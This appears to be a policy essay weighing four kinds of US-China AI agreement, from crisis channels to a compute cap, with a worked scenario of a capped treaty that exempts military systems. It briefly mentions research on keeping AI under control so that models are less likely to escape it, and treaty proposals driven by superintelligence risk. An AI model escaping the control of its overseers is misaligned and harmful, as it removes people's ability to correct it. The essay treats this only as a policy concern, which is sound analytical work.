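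Lonergan treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, so she judges it by whether it reduces secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She notes that a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. The strongest objection is that such measures tend to fail in the crises they are meant for, as when China's defence minister declined the American call about the balloon in 2023. Regular use may help, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want the two governments to get used to talking before anything goes wrong. A channel that fails leaves neither side weaker than before, unless leaders take more risks because they expect it to work.

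### A rule that humans take part in decisions to use force

A rule that nobody can verify may still hold if each side would follow it regardless of what the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the 2024 nuclear statement this way in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They write that neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce their decisions. A state would endanger itself by handing its nuclear launches to a machine, so it has little reason to cheat.

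Few other military decisions are like this. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only case in which the United States and China would both give up AI's advantages (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other AI agreements.

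The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, covers much more than nuclear weapons. He said that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. That is hard to accept for weapons that are valuable because they are fast. If one side's drones fire two seconds after finding a target and the other side's wait twenty seconds for a person to approve, the first side can fire ten times in the time the second takes to fire once. Each army would have a reason to remove the person or to interpret "involved" loosely.

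Outsiders could read training manuals and watch exercises, but they could not see which software was running in a war. A side that broke the rule by automating more would gain an advantage, and the other might discover the breach only in combat, when its opponent's weapons reacted faster than any person could. The rule therefore carries some risk of secret breaches and a larger risk of overconfidence. A version limited to nuclear weapons and the networks that control them would carry less of both risks, since each side would want to follow it anyway.

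### Exchanging safety and testing methods

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly, without bargaining. The experts would compare how they test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or make errors that could damage infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would also not press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

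They take the idea of "parallel" work from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that each country should make its models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help each learn better methods and see how seriously the other takes a risk. He says officials cannot rely on a Chinese assurance that a laboratory tests for something, but after a detailed discussion they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought about it.

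The main danger is that a method for testing an ability may also help a laboratory create it. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If the 2 per cent were a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency triples each year, the gain would equal about a week of ordinary progress. Ten such techniques would add up to about two months, a noticeable part of an American lead of seven or eight months. The side that learned more from the other would gain. At first that would probably be China, since Sheehan says technical research on frontier AI safety is newer there. He thinks the United States could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models.

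Failure would show early, as it did in Geneva in 2024. McGuire recalls that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Chinese science and industry ministries also took part, in supporting roles. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a Washington think tank that favours free markets, similarly criticises the American side, arguing that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety.

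The best objection to the parallel approach is that it is too slow. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss red lines only after the two sides had gradually rebuilt some trust, and Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough. Better tests also would not stop a government that feared falling behind from releasing a dangerous model. These are reasons to want more than an exchange, but they do not show that an exchange makes war more likely.

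### A limit on training compute

A compute cap is the only one of the four agreements that would stop either country from building something it wants. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards such systems, for decades if necessary. Their treaty would have these main terms:

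- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.
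- A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and other countries would join under pressure or in return for benefits.

The limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in the earlier examples and a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24.

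That margin would not last if research continued. With algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year, after about eighteen months a one-year run on those 16 chips could match what 10^24 operations achieved at the start. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress.

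They reject several easier versions of the treaty for similar reasons. If countries listed their chips voluntarily, each would assume the other was hiding some. Tracking only new chips would miss the existing ones, and a few hidden chips would be just as dangerous even if the world had many more. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short to make AI safe.

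Even this treaty would have gaps. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal data centres on the seabed, and calls finding undeclared sites a critical challenge. It is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train frontier models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on how to catch violators could also guide them.

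The strongest reply to Scher and colleagues is that closing the gaps creates another path to war. If a state kept working towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. These could include sabotage or an air strike, possibly against a nuclear power. The treaty would reduce displacement and hidden racing, but it would give states a reason to attack each other over the remaining violations. Scher and colleagues would accept these dangers because they think the alternative could be extinction. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely would reasonably judge the treaty too dangerous.

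The treaty would also leave chips in place so people could keep using existing AI. Its drafters admit that this makes breakout quicker. They say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead and that neither government is ready to sign. In September Bessent rejected even a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

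The table below compares the four kinds of agreement. The risk ratings are judgements based on the history and examples in earlier sections.

| | Incident channel | Human-involvement rule | Exchange of testing methods | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves free | All weapons, chips and models | All weapons and models, and how much the human does | All weapons, chips and models | Algorithms, running models and, unless limited too, chips |
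| What outsiders can check | Whether someone answers | Manuals and exercises, but not software in use | Whether a shared method works | Chips at declared sites and, with more difficulty, their work |
| Who gains if it fails | An attacker who reports a false accident | The side that automates more | The side that learns more than it teaches | A cheat, or the side with more chips at expiry |
| How failure would show | An unanswered call or an unreported incident | Reactions too fast for a person, probably in combat | Experts stop attending, or talks turn to export controls | Missing chips, unexplained power use or a surprisingly good model |
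| Frozen balance | None | None | None | High if chip stocks grow unequally |
| Displacement | None | Low | Low | High |
| Hidden racing | Low | Moderate | Low | High |
| Lulling | Low | Moderate to high | Low | Moderate |

### Talk, sign or race

R Street wants the two governments to talk but sign nothing. It objects only to binding limits, and would accept crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to build consensus on military AI. As warnings, it cites Japan, which left the naval treaties and built freely while its rivals' navies were still organised around the old limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the ban on biological weapons while secretly breaking it. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because nobody can tell what a model can do by counting its parameters.

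The point about tonnage is strong, but the history gives R Street less support. The United States and Britain had built less than the naval treaties allowed, and the Soviet programme began decades before the convention, which had no inspections. Refusing to sign would also not have given anyone more information about either country's plans.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further, seeing even international frameworks for governing AI as a way to attack the United States. They expect American courts to enforce any treaty on American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. Even if both sides complied, they think China would gain from slowing everyone else because it is behind. They also argue that a country that obeys a ban learns less about the banned weapons than a country that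 cheats. For example, under a compute cap, American engineers might not recognise what a larger Chinese model could do, because they would never have trained a model that large.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people, and have the United States move as fast as possible. But denial works badly at present, judging by the evidence they cite of smuggling through Singapore and of at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They want much stricter enforcement, which would need some of the same chip tracking as a compute cap. They also cite estimates that such controls have a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the United States would have an advantage it expected to lose, and China would be especially weak for a few years. Powell's model suggests the United States might then want to settle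 disputes early.

McGuire combines talks with pressure. He thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, so he wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that a frightened China would be more willing to accept even modest limits on American AI in return, and more likely to comply for fear of being caught. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Japan agreed in 1922 to hold its capital-ship tonnage to 60 per cent of America's, partly because it could not win an open race, but in 1973 Brezhnev refused to stop testing multiple-warhead missiles while the United States kept its own. The pressure could also convince Beijing that Washington would use any later agreement to keep China weak.

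The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants both countries to discuss slowing down, or "pacing the frontier". It borrows the phrase from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed. Before the September talks, it proposed:

- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slower development
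- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions
- publication of research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The Center for American Progress argues that publishing such research would help the United States even if China kept its own secret, because Chinese models would become less likely to escape control. This makes the proposal unusually safe against cheating. The next step, pacing, is weaker because the open letter did not define it and any binding form would raise the same problems as a compute cap. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel but have not published a shared definition of a threat.

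### Chinese distrust of rules made by the leader

American critics disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg say it strongly prefers international arms control for AI, while McGuire says it is extremely sceptical of arms control. Both could be partly right if Beijing favours rules that restrain the leading country and resists rules that would keep China behind. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. This is an American summary of their views, but Chinese writers on AI express a related distrust.

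Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says Bessent presented the AI talks as a way to set rules from a position of strength. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was in the lead, and that it would spread American "best practices" and "values" to the world. The commentary treats advanced chips as the most easily checked test of either side's sincerity. MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan all want to keep chip controls out of the talks, so under their plan China would have to set aside the issue that some Chinese experts use to judge American motives.

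Distrust has already affected chip sales. Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, on the condition that the chips pass through the United States for testing and that the American government receive a share of the revenue. Fudan University reports that these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. In November Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which he attributed to their efforts to build their own chips. A compute cap that relied on monitoring devices in American chips would raise the same suspicion. Devices that both countries designed and could take apart would have a better chance of being accepted.

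China's state broadcaster set two conditions for the September talks, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. It said the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and should prove that its rules work on its own companies before asking China to restrict models. Beijing would therefore probably reject a cap that applied to Chinese laboratories but let American ones continue under another label.

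Xiao is less suspicious of arms control and counts it among the ways the Cold War superpowers managed shared risks, but considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic while trust is so low. Xiao instead proposes exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on system failures, work on shared terms and communication about incidents, which is close to what Sheehan wants. Chinese and American moderates therefore both support the agreements with the lowest risks but disagree about limits.

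### A three-year cap that exempts military systems

Suppose the United States and China agree that for three years nobody may train a civilian model with more than 10^26 operations. The agreement does not limit chips, and no other agreement replaces it when it expires. Inspectors can visit civilian data centres, but both armed forces insist on an exemption for military systems. The Joint Chiefs' demand for underground nuclear tests in 1963 suggests that such an exemption is plausible.

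The numbers below are invented. The United States starts with 7 million chips and China with 1 million. As in the earlier example, the American stock doubles each year and the Chinese stock grows by half. Each country puts 5 per cent of its chips in military sites in year one and 20 per cent by the start of year three. The last two rows show how much training those chips could do in 100 days.

| | Start of year one | Start of year three | Expiry |
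|---|---|---|---|
| American chips | 7 million | 28 million | 56 million |
| Chinese chips | 1 million | 2.25 million | 3.4 million |
| Share at military sites | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| American military training capacity | 12 times the cap | 190 times | 390 times |
| Chinese military training capacity | 1.7 times the cap | 16 times | 23 times |

In the first year, both countries keep the agreement. American laboratories finish civilian models just under the cap, and the Pentagon pays for a much larger one at a closed site. The laboratories compete for the contract because it is their only legal way to train a model that large. China declares some of its companies' clusters military. Neither side can object to what the other trains, because a general-purpose model is useful to an army and to almost everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a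 fraudulent email campaign and help design a protein.

The civilian cap then becomes less effective, because a company that has trained a large military model can use it to write and check training data for a permitted civilian model. Inspectors see a training run below the limit, but the resulting model is more capable than the limit was meant to allow. The other state suspects cheating but has no right to enter the military site, where it could find out.

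By year three, inspectors have reported two years of compliance, and legislators in Washington may think the race has slowed. Intelligence agencies know that military sites use far more electricity, but they cannot tell whether the chips there are training a model or running thousands of copies of an old one. China has 450,000 military chips. If American estimates were as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, they would range from about 200,000 to 1.1 million. A cautious planner would prepare for the higher figure and ask for more military chips, and Chinese planners would notice.

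China has more to fear than the United States because its military training capacity has fallen from a seventh of the American level to a twelfth, though its best civilian models are still close to American ones. Other countries may also be catching up. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach them in a couple of years. Both governments would then have another reason to prepare for the end of the cap.

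In the last months of the cap, the two sides want different terms for extending it. The United States can let the cap end, because its civilian chips outnumber China's by almost 17 to 1. It could also accept a longer cap that kept the military exemption. China wants to extend the civilian limit and close the exemption, since each would protect it from the larger American stock. Each side prepares a large civilian run in case the talks fail. If a crisis over Taiwan begins then, Chinese leaders may believe their position will be much worse within months, and American leaders may read Chinese urgency as preparation for an attack.

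Nobody has cheated, but all four risks have appeared. Nuclear weapons would still make a deliberate war unattractive, and both armies would have trained large models without the agreement. The cap did harm only to the extent that it moved more chips into closed sites or made each side's progress harder to see. If the armed forces would have used 10 per cent of the chips without a cap, the cap doubled their share. It also slowed civilian AI and brought inspectors into civilian sites, which might have prevented some mistakes. On these assumptions, the agreement would probably leave the two countries closer to war at expiry than no agreement would, because it shifted the race to the most secret and threatening part of AI and then ended all at once.

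A smaller exemption would change the result most. If each army could have only 50,000 exempt chips, its capacity would stay at 1.7 times the cap in every 100 days, and neither side would gain from a larger stock. To verify the quota, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and check the power supply of military sites, but they would not need to see what the chips did. China would probably like an equal quota. The United States would give up more, and might agree only if it was seriously worried about Chinese military AI.

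Negotiators could also exempt the use of AI from the cap, but not its training. Armies could then run any permitted model and adapt it with small amounts of secret data, but they could not train a larger one. They would keep most of the practical benefits, and laboratories could no longer legally get round the cap. Raising the limit steadily after year three would remove much of the remaining danger at expiry.

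Fujimoto and Benz would reverse the exemption by monitoring the compute that armed forces use to develop AI and leaving beneficial civilian work alone. They suspect that compute predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Their approach would reassure each side about the systems it fears most. But inspectors would have to enter the places that both governments most want to keep closed, and a state could still train a large civilian model and then give it to its army.
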